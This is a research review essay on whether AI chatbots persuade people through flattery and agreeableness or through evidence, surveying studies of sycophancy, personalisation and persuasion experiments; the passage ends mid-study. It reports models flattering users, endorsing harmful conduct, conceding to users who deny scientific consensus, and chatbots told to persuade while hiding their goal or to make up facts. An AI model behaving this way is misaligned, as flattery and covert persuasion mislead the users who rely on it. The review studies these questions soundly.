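The best-known failure of preference training came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback when tuning the model.

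This explanation fits the mechanism well. Short-term feedback records whether a reply pleased someone at the time, and a compliment can please someone even if the advice turns out badly. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when users rate replies to their own messages, which may be how this feedback was collected. But the explanation is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own product, not the result of an experiment that changed only the feedback.

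The Decoder also reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately used RLHF to make a model flattering after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

Developers can also train for warmth directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained language models to be warmer and more empathetic, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues report can make models less accurate and more sycophantic. The experiment that steered praise and false agreement separately showed that manner and substance are separable inside a model, but training aimed at one can still change the other. Isley and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when they told models to be more receptive and some also became more deferential.

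A warmer chatbot may therefore persuade less because its arguments are worse or it concedes too early, rather than because of how people respond to warmth.

### Memory and personalisation

Assistants increasingly have information about their users from saved profiles or earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects sycophancy in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one from a different user. A long piece of analytical text lowered it slightly, so the extra length didn't cause the increases.

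In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured manner and substance separately. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a randomly chosen user profile, and a language model judged which reply had more of each quality. If profiles made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised reply half the time.

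| How often the personalised reply had more of each quality | Personal advice | Reddit quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

When giving advice, the models became gentler and more validating, but they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. Conversion requires both, and the models did both without instructions on how to use the profile.

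The result was different in debates. Each model first argued for a position, and the user then said that they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. When the user disagreed, the personalised reply was more open to their view in 72.6 percent of comparisons. In one model that the researchers examined more closely, basic demographic details were enough to produce this effect, but neutral text with no personal relevance did not produce it.

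The two studies tested different situations, which may explain why their findings on advice seem to conflict. Kelley and Riedl removed most of the user's own framing from the advice questions and attached profiles at random. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages in which the user pressed for agreement, and matched each message to a profile. A profile may help a model give more independent advice when the user has no strong view, but make it more likely to give in when the user does.

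### Comparing chatbots with people

None of this shows that assistants are more accommodating than people, which is the first premise of the agreeableness claim. In the best comparison so far, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), researchers gave 11 models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

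On the advice questions, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says they did so "49% more often than humans", which sounds like a relative increase, but the gap is in percentage points. A relative increase of 49 percent over the human rate of 39 percent would put the models at 58 percent. The paper's chart shows them averaging 48 percentage points above the human rate, and the earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives their rates, which range from 77 to 94 percent and average 87.

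There is a catch, however. These rates cover only the answers that clearly took a side. The researchers left out answers that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, because human judges couldn't reliably tell those two apart. That removed most of the answers, and the comparison looks different with them put back:

| | Endorsed the user, among answers that took a side | Endorsed the user, among all answers | Openly disapproved, among all answers |
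|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 12% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 40% | 2% |

By this count, GPT-4o endorsed users only 7 percentage points more often than people did, and Mistral-7B endorsed them slightly less often. But all 11 models rarely criticised anyone. They openly disapproved in 2 to 7 percent of their answers, compared with about 19 percent for people.

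Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the crowd had said yes. On average, the models sided with the user in 51 percent of them. One user had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top human answer said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

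The human figure is zero only because of how the researchers selected the posts. Another person judging the same posts would sometimes disagree with the crowd, so the true gap is probably smaller than 51 points. The models also varied widely, with Gemini siding with the user in 18 percent of these cases and Qwen in 79 percent, according to The Decoder.

A third set of 6,560 statements described harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the user in 47 percent of the replies that took a side. There was no human comparison for this set.

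Good evidence shows that chatbots are more reluctant than people to tell users they are wrong, but it has two weaknesses as support for the first link. It measures whether chatbots endorse what someone did, which is agreement in substance rather than manner. It also compares chatbots with strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, who weren't trying to persuade anyone.

The paper also helps explain why the behaviour has lasted. Participants in its experiments rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, so training on such ratings will tend to produce more such replies.

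### Sustained argument and newer models

Most of these tests use a single message, but persuasion takes place over several. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The 38 topics ranged from abortion and pensions to whether the Earth is round. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. In some conversations it kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in others it argued one side with growing force without ever asking.

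Each assistant talked with a user who supported the claim and, separately, with one who opposed it. The researchers classed the assistant as sycophantic on that topic if it ended up agreeing with both.

| Share of topics on which the assistant mirrored the user | User asks for an opinion | User argues a side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
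| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% |

The paper's abstract describes the increase as two- to threefold, but the medians rise by a factor of about 1.6. An assistant that concedes to a good argument isn't necessarily being sycophantic, and a skilled debater can make a good case for either side of a question like pension reform. That explanation is weaker for vaccines, climate change and evolution, where some assistants also conceded to users who rejected the scientific consensus.

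Kelley and Riedl found the same drift in longer debates. They had one copy of a Qwen model defend a position against another copy for ten rounds, and the defender became more likely to switch sides with each round. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent made no significant difference, but the defender switched more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience.

Whether newer assistants are less sycophantic depends on the developer and the test. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 on the same questions. On personal advice, both endorsed the user in 91 percent of the answers that took a side. On harmful conduct, GPT-5 endorsed the user less often than GPT-4o, at 57 percent against 67, though it took a clear side on only 502 of the statements. In the debate test, GPT-5.4 still mirrored the user on three-quarters of topics, while both Claude models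 did this much less often. The even newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did not favour the user by default in the quarrels that Isley and colleagues used. No single test has covered one developer's models from 2024 to late 2026, so these results can't establish a general trend. But the low scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 show that an assistant can hold its position under pressure.

Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy is a fixed penalty on answers that agree with a mistaken user. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the raters' preference and leave the model at 50 percent, where it started. This requires reliably detecting such agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their views.

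This kind of penalty also applies only to agreement in substance, so it doesn't discourage compliments. A model trained this way could stop telling users they are right but still tell them how thoughtful they are while arguing against them.

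## The first persuasion contests and the explanations offered, 2023 to 2025

After ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, researchers began to test language models against people in persuasion contests. The models did at least as well as the people, and researchers offered various explanations, which at first rarely included praise or agreement. The scores from these years are out of date, because developers have replaced the models and the contests of 2026 used expert persuaders instead of ordinary people recruited online. But the explanations from this period are still alternatives to the claim that AI persuades by being agreeable.

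### What researchers expected

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) listed reasons why AI might persuade better than people do. A model can write many candidate replies and send the one most likely to work. It doesn't get tired and has no reputation to protect, so it can keep talking to someone most people would find exhausting. Because it is cheap to run, a chatbot can encourage a patient to exercise every day, while a doctor may see that patient only every few months. If a chatbot plays the part of a professional, users may also credit it with a professional's knowledge.

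Burtell and Woodside also gave reasons to doubt AI's persuasive power. A chatbot has no body language and can't speak from personal experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it recommends. They noted that people may distrust a new technology or the company behind it, but might equally trust machines more than each other.

None of these reasons involves flattery or agreement. Patience comes closest, but a patient persuader doesn't have to praise anyone. Burtell and Woodside did worry that someone could exploit the trust people build up with companion chatbots such as Xiaoice, whose makers reported an average of 23 conversational turns per session, compared with nine in text messages between people. But trust built over a long relationship doesn't explain why someone would change their mind after ten minutes with a chatbot they had never used before.

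### Debates with and without personal data

Personal data seemed to matter most in one of the earliest contests. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 live online, over several short rounds. The opponent either did or did not have personal details about the participant. People who debated GPT-4 with those details had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The share of people who moved would rise by less than the odds. If 30 percent moved towards a human opponent, for example, odds 81.7 percent higher would mean that about 44 percent moved towards GPT-4.

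Without the personal details, GPT-4 still did better than people, but the gap could easily have been chance (p = 0.31). This doesn't show that the details made the difference, because one condition can give a clear result and another an unclear one even when the two don't really differ. A much larger experiment later found that personal data helped only slightly.

The debate format also makes this a poor test of agreeableness. Debate opponents have to disagree, so the only form of agreeableness that could have helped was a pleasant manner, which the experiment didn't vary.

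### Paid persuaders and the language of conviction

The human persuaders in early contests often had little reason to try hard. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered theirs a bonus in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to steer the quiz takers towards particular answers by text chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered another group of quiz takers. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

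Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. A third set was about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right.

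| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude therefore moved people further in both directions. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had a clear advantage over human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned between the two.

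Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, though Burtell and Woodside might have expected its tirelessness to help it. The lead began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about a point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The humans were as persuasive at the end as at the start. Quiz takers went along with Claude 72.6 percent of the time, but only 60.5 percent of the time after a question on which it had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right one. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

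In a later version of the paper, the researchers searched the chats for reasons Claude had won. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. It also hedged less and used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which linguists call maximizers. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much each feature contributed.

Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. Length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so conviction can't be the whole explanation. The analysis was also exploratory, and no persuaders had been randomly assigned to sound certain.

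The researchers ran the same analysis on how positive the persuader's wording was, a trait close to an accommodating manner. Persuaders with more positive wording succeeded more often, but Claude's wording was no more positive than the humans' (the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero). Multiplying that difference by the estimated effect of positive wording, 10.9, gives about −0.2 points, so positivity explained none of Claude's lead.

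That is weak evidence against the claim. Positive wording is a crude measure of praise or validation, and a persuader has little to validate in a quiz question about who swam the English Channel, since people are less invested in such answers than in their politics.

### Polite chatbots and voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with chatbots that argued for leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

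The researchers also classified the chatbots' strategies and found that politeness and evidence were the most common. The chatbots were often accommodating, but how often they used a strategy does not show whether it persuaded anyone. The case for evidence is stronger, because the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

### Eight strategies compared

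*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported the largest experiments of the period. Published in *Science* in 2025, it described three experiments in Britain that covered 19 models and 707 political issues. They had 76,977 participants in total, though some people took part more than once. Unlike Hackenburg's 2026 contest, these experiments had no human persuaders, so they can show what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another but not why chatbots beat people.

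The researchers told each model to win the user's support for a stance without revealing that goal. If the user already agreed, the model had to make them agree more strongly. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points, rising to 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed. So the chatbots were persuading opponents as well as strengthening supporters' agreement, although opponents had more room to move on the scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift.

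Each model received one of eight sets of instructions at random. The effects below are averaged across the experiments and measured against a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The counts of fact-checkable claims come from the third experiment, which used only leading commercial models.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic instruction | Claims per conversation |
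|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among several strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about individual people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
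| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the user's values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen and validate first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The basic instruction produced a shift of 8.3 points. The information strategy raised that effect by more than a quarter, while deep canvassing cut it by nearly a fifth, the worst result of the eight strategies. The deep canvassing instructions told models to help users feel "heard, understood, and validated", which is very close to an accommodating manner. When Santoro and colleagues tested human canvassers, good listening did not reduce persuasion.

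But the instructions also told the chatbot to ask questions first and to offer evidence only once it understood the user's view. Conversations averaged about seven turns, so a chatbot that spent the first few listening had less time to argue. That delay could have caused the loss even if the validation helped. The basic version was probably pleasant too, because training on human approval had already made these assistants accommodating. The two versions therefore probably differed mainly in how much time they spent listening.

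Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that people may perceive an AI as less empathetic than a human, which would particularly weaken listening and storytelling when a chatbot uses them. The results don't show that these strategies work badly when people use them.

### How much the facts explain

Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, though the data were compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99. In a further analysis, claim density explained 44 percent of the differences in persuasion between all the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not the share of persuasion that facts caused.

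Some of the results fit this pattern badly. In the third experiment, the norms strategy produced nearly eight more claims per conversation than the basic instruction but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Deep canvassing produced two fewer claims than the basic instruction, which at the average rate should have made it about 0.6 points less persuasive, but it was 3.5 points less persuasive. Something else about that strategy reduced its effect, and a likely reason is that it started arguing late in the conversation.

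The claims also didn't have to be true to persuade people. The newer of two GPT-4o versions got 62 percent of its claims right when using the information strategy and 78 percent when using the others. But inventing evidence didn't seem to help, because when the researchers told a Llama model it could make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The effects of information and conviction are also hard to separate here. The strategies were randomly assigned, but the number of claims was not, and models given the information strategy were told to present their facts "clearly and authoritatively". A chatbot that follows this instruction will probably sound more confident as well as better informed.

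### Training, size and personal data

Personal data increased persuasion much less than the debates with GPT-4 had suggested. Giving the models details such as the user's age, politics and reasons for their view added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version of personalization added more than one point. This estimate is far more precise than the one from the debates because it comes from many more participants.

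Burtell and Woodside's idea of choosing among candidate replies worked better. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion, then had it pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and 0.6 for commercial ones. The method rewards replies that change minds, unlike ordinary preference training, which rewards replies that people like. If flattery were a powerful persuader, the method should have favoured flattering replies. It raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points and leaves most of the gain unexplained.

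*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it had only three to five results for each family. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough data to find a difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version by 8.6. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would, by comparison, add about 1.6 points.

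The difference between the two versions might reflect sycophancy, since the newer one came out about a month before OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update. Outside the information strategy, the newer version was 3.3 points more persuasive, but it also made about 6.5 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 1.9 of those points. A more accommodating manner or better-chosen facts might explain some of the remaining 1.4. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing strategies and may not hold between models.

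Another comparison limits how much of the persuasion can come from the chatbot's responses to the user. A 200-word message from GPT-4o, with no conversation, moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. A one-off message can be warm, but it can't praise the reader's replies or soften its answers to their objections. If the two effects simply add up, responding to the user accounts for about a third of the conversation's effect, and that third includes rebuttals and extra facts as well as praise.

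### The rival explanations

Agreeableness entered this research gradually. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) drew on Communication Accommodation Theory, which describes how people in conversation adapt their language, style and stance to each other. The theory comes close to the agreeableness claim, but it covers conversation in general and doesn't single out flattery. By October 2026, Frantzi and colleagues were describing sycophancy as a proposed mechanism of undue influence. They asked whether opinion change comes from a model's "bias and argumentative capacity, or simply by its agreeableness".

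By then the sycophancy explanation had four main alternatives. More than one explanation may be right, since a chatbot can be well informed, confident and kind at once. But the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Why chatbots would have an advantage | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Information | They can produce relevant facts faster than people can | Limiting them to as many claims as a person makes should remove much of their lead |
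| Conviction | They state their case without hesitation | The same facts should persuade less in hedged wording |
| Personalisation | They can fit an argument to the individual | Taking away what they know about the user should weaken them |
| Perceived neutrality | People assume that a machine has nothing to gain | Telling users who instructed the chatbot, and why, should weaken it |
| Accommodating manner | They praise, validate and never lose patience | The same arguments should persuade less in a plain tone |

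At the end of 2025, information was the best-supported explanation, and personalisation looked like a minor factor. Conviction was supported by one promising but exploratory result, and perceived neutrality had barely been tested. Hackenburg and colleagues told all their models to hide their goal, so they couldn't measure what happens when users know that goal. Schoenegger and colleagues did warn quiz takers that their partner might be unhelpful, and Claude still beat the human persuaders, which suggests that it didn't need to seem entirely impartial.

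The evidence on whether an accommodating manner makes AI more persuasive was mostly indirect. Claude won the quiz contest without sounding more positive than people did, and chatbots told to listen and validate did worse than chatbots told to give facts. But in both comparisons the arguments differed along with the manner, so neither isolated the effect of manner.

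## Experiments that removed or added rapport and warmth

The best-known case of a chatbot changing firm beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the theory, while others chatted with it about a neutral topic. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the conversations reduced belief in the theory by 20 percent on average, an effect that was just as strong two months later. This is conversion, because the chatbot argued against something every participant believed.

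The chatbot was also very polite. One participant thought aliens had visited a Miami shopping mall, because so many police officers had turned up for what the media called a fight among juveniles. The chatbot said it appreciated this perspective and that the night sounded "like quite an event", then explained why police sometimes respond in large numbers. The participant's belief fell from 78 to 12 on a 100-point scale.

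When the Nieman Lab journalist asked about the chatbot's politeness, Rand agreed that the chatbot "does a lot of rapport building" but said that it worked just as well when the researchers told it to stop doing this and present the facts. Rand guessed that an outright rude chatbot would do worse.

### Taking the rapport out

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments from that follow-up research. A first version circulated in 2025, and the full version came out in November 2026. In the first experiment, 1,290 participants talked to GPT-4 about a theory they had chosen. Their initial belief in it averaged 82 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to the original treatment or to a version that changed one feature of it.

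To see how each version changed the chatbot's behaviour, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the chatbot's first message on 16 persuasion strategies, then combined the ratings into five scores. The rapport score mostly reflects how far the chatbot built a respectful relationship, found common ground, showed patience and addressed the user's feelings. The evidence score mostly reflects rebuttals, such as conflicting evidence and alternative explanations. The last two columns show how many standard deviations each of these two scores was from its value in the original treatment.

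| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Rapport | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Just-the-Facts | Chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | −1.42 | −0.17 |
| Concise | Chatbot had instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 | −1.12 | −0.35 |
| No Facts | Chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −0.03 | −1.90 |
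| Adversarial | Participants read that this was a debate | 11.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Overt | Participants read that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | No clear change | No clear change |

Two more versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and made no clear difference.

The Just-the-Facts chatbot's rapport fell by 1.42 standard deviations, which on a bell curve is the distance from the middle to the lowest tenth. But it kept nearly all of its evidence and was as persuasive as the original. The No Facts chatbot kept its rapport, lost its evidence and was only about a third as persuasive. Among participants who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5 percent ended below it after the original conversation, 17.5 percent after Just-the-Facts and 5.7 percent after No Facts.

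This result fits the experiment with human canvassers, in which good listening did not make a story more persuasive. It is also stronger evidence than the deep canvassing result from the large British experiments, because both chatbots here addressed the user's reasons from their first message. In the British experiments, the chatbot that listened and validated also started arguing later.

Just-the-Facts still changed more than the chatbot's manner. Its instructions replaced the goal of persuading the user with that of giving accurate information about the evidence. They didn't mention politeness or rapport, and the rapport disappeared as a side effect. The chatbot also made about 33 factual claims per conversation, compared with 26 or 27 in the original, and the extra claims could have offset any persuasion lost with the rapport. They would add about 2 points at the 0.30 points per claim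 that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for political issues.

The Concise version makes that explanation less likely. It had much less rapport than the original and about a third fewer claims, but belief fell by at least as much. Brevity itself may have helped, though, because the concise messages contained more claims per hundred words and some people may prefer to read less.

No Facts is a poor test of what rapport can do by itself, because the ban on reasoning made the chatbot behave strangely. It told someone who thought the moon landing was fake that the theory was "like a thrilling book or movie". About 24 percent of the participants who explained their reaction to this version complained that the chatbot was superficial or off topic, compared with 4 percent for the other versions. Part of the 3.8-point fall in belief also came from something other than persuasion, since people in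 the second experiment who talked to an AI about something unrelated lowered their belief by 1.4 points. Subtracting this leaves roughly 2.4 points for rapport, storytelling and the chatbot's plain statement that the theory was false together.

A gentle manner may even have hidden the disagreement from some people, and a chatbot can't change the mind of someone who doesn't notice that it disagrees with them. In the No Facts group, 13 percent of explanations suggested that the AI had merely confirmed what the participant already believed, compared with 7.5 percent in the other groups. The difference was only just significant, and the model that sorted the explanations made some mistakes in this category.

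People who had changed their minds mostly credited new facts and clear logic. Some also mentioned that the chatbot was polite or patient, and a few of those who hadn't changed their minds found it cold. These accounts are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions. People often don't know what persuaded them, and they may find it awkward to say they dropped a belief about 9/11 because a chatbot was nice to them.

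### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The experiment could only detect large differences between versions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, it has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result. The standard error for Just-the-Facts was 2.20 points, so the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect was

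2.8 × 2.20 ≈ 6.2 points

or 57 percent of the original effect. For all the versions that showed no clear difference, the figure was between 53 and 63 percent. If rapport had produced a third of the original effect, this experiment would more likely than not have missed it.

Just-the-Facts was an estimated 0.6 points more persuasive than the original. The difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 3.7 points less persuasive to 4.9 points more. A loss of 3.7 points would mean that removing the rapport reduced the effect by about a third. For the Concise version, the largest plausible loss was only 1.5 points.

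Costello and colleagues also report that the data favour "no difference" for Just-the-Facts by about nine to one. They compared "no difference" with a broad range of possible differences, in which 20 points would not have been surprising, so the ratio is mainly evidence against large effects. When they halved the width of that range, the ratio fell to less than five to one.

Differences between individual conversations also suggest that rapport mattered little. After adjusting for the version of the chatbot and its other scores, one standard deviation more evidence was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, while the same increase in rapport was associated with a 0.1-point smaller fall (plausible range: 2.2 points smaller to 1.9 points larger). Even at the favourable end of that range, the rapport that Just-the-Facts lost would account for only about 2.5 points of belief change.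 But rapport was not randomly assigned within each version. If the chatbot was gentler with people who seemed harder to persuade, this analysis would understate the benefit of rapport.

So rapport was not the main reason these conversations worked, but it may have contributed a few points. A contribution of 3.7 points would be nearly half of the 8.2-point lead that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026 for chatbots over members of the public. The comparison is loose, because their study was about British policy and these conversations were about conspiracy theories. Human persuaders build rapport too, so rapport would add to the chatbots' lead only to the extent that they gain more from it than people do.

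The rapport score also doesn't measure flattery, because none of the 16 strategies was praise. It therefore doesn't show whether the Just-the-Facts chatbot stopped complimenting people or only stopped looking for common ground. The scores cover only the first of the chatbot's three messages.

No one tested Rand's guess about rudeness either, though an older experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) tried three approaches on 813 Hungarians. Rational arguments and ridicule of believers both reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but encouraging empathy with the people the theories accuse had no effect. However, the researchers chose well-known theories, and someone who has just explained their own theory to a chatbot might take ridicule more personally.

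### One message instead of a conversation

In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2 and tested how much more persuasive the chatbot was when it responded to people's replies. They randomly assigned 903 people to the full three-round conversation, to a single message that answered the reasons they had given, or to a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or whether cats make better companions than dogs.

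| | Fall in belief (points) | Changed sides, of those who began above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | 1.5% |

After subtracting the change in the unrelated conversations, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. Five percent of people dropped out of the full conversation, compared with less than 1 percent for the single message, and those who left may have been the ones it was failing to persuade. If everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, the single message would have had about 82 percent of the full conversation's effect.

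The back-and-forth as a whole therefore accounts for about a fifth of the effect, and at most about two-fifths. Some of that share must come from facts, because the chatbot sent three messages in the full conversation and could answer new objections. Its kind responses to replies can account for only the rest. In the large British experiments on politics, the back-and-forth accounted for a larger share, about a third.

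The second experiment provides less evidence about warmth in general. The model got the same instructions for the single message as for the full conversation, except that it was told not to end with a question. The single message could therefore open just as warmly, and a compliment in the first line may have most of the effect that compliments can have.

### Who people thought they were talking to

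The Adversarial and Overt versions in the first experiment tested a different idea, that people let their guard down because they think a chatbot is neutral. These versions changed only the introduction for participants, not the chatbot's instructions. Calling the conversation a debate made no clear difference. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase.

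This was a mild test of perceived neutrality, because participants in the Overt group read that the AI would try to persuade them and, in the next sentence, that "the AI is neutral and non-judgmental". The researchers had added the warning to the standard introduction without removing that line.

Other research suggests that a chatbot's perceived motives can affect how persuasive it is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar reduction when people see a model as politically biased. The stronger of its two treatments lowered ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

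The conspiracy conversations also worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, giving them 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand. The treatment reduced belief by about 17 points among people with high trust and 11 points among those with low trust.

A stricter test is to tell people that the chatbot is a person, as *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) did with some of its 955 participants. Each participant described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief with little evidence behind it, and an AI model argued against it using facts. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. The conversations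 reduced both kinds of belief, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

If people discount praise from a person, who may want something, more than praise from a chatbot, the label "human expert" should have made the model less persuasive, but it didn't noticeably do so. This is only an indirect test, because people have little reason to suspect an expert in a research study of flattering them for gain. A human-like tone also isn't necessarily warm, since many people are curt.

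*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it. If that is right, seeing a chatbot as AI makes people less receptive to its messages.

### Adding praise and emojis

Removing rapport from a chatbot can show whether rapport was necessary for persuasion, but not whether adding more would help. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) added warmth to a plain chatbot and kept its arguments the same, which is close to the ideal test of manner described in the first section.

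The experiment used a fictional city called Harborview, so participants had no existing opinion about it to defend. The city was planning a flood barrier, and experts had recommended setting aside a large budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. The 407 British participants read the experts' assessment, said whether they would approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

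The researchers wrote the assistant's counterarguments in advance and used the same ones for everyone. They varied the presentation in two ways. The warm assistant opened with a greeting such as "Great question" and used emojis throughout its answer, while the neutral one did neither. The tailored assistant explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, while the untailored one gave plain explanations.

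| Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 8.2 |

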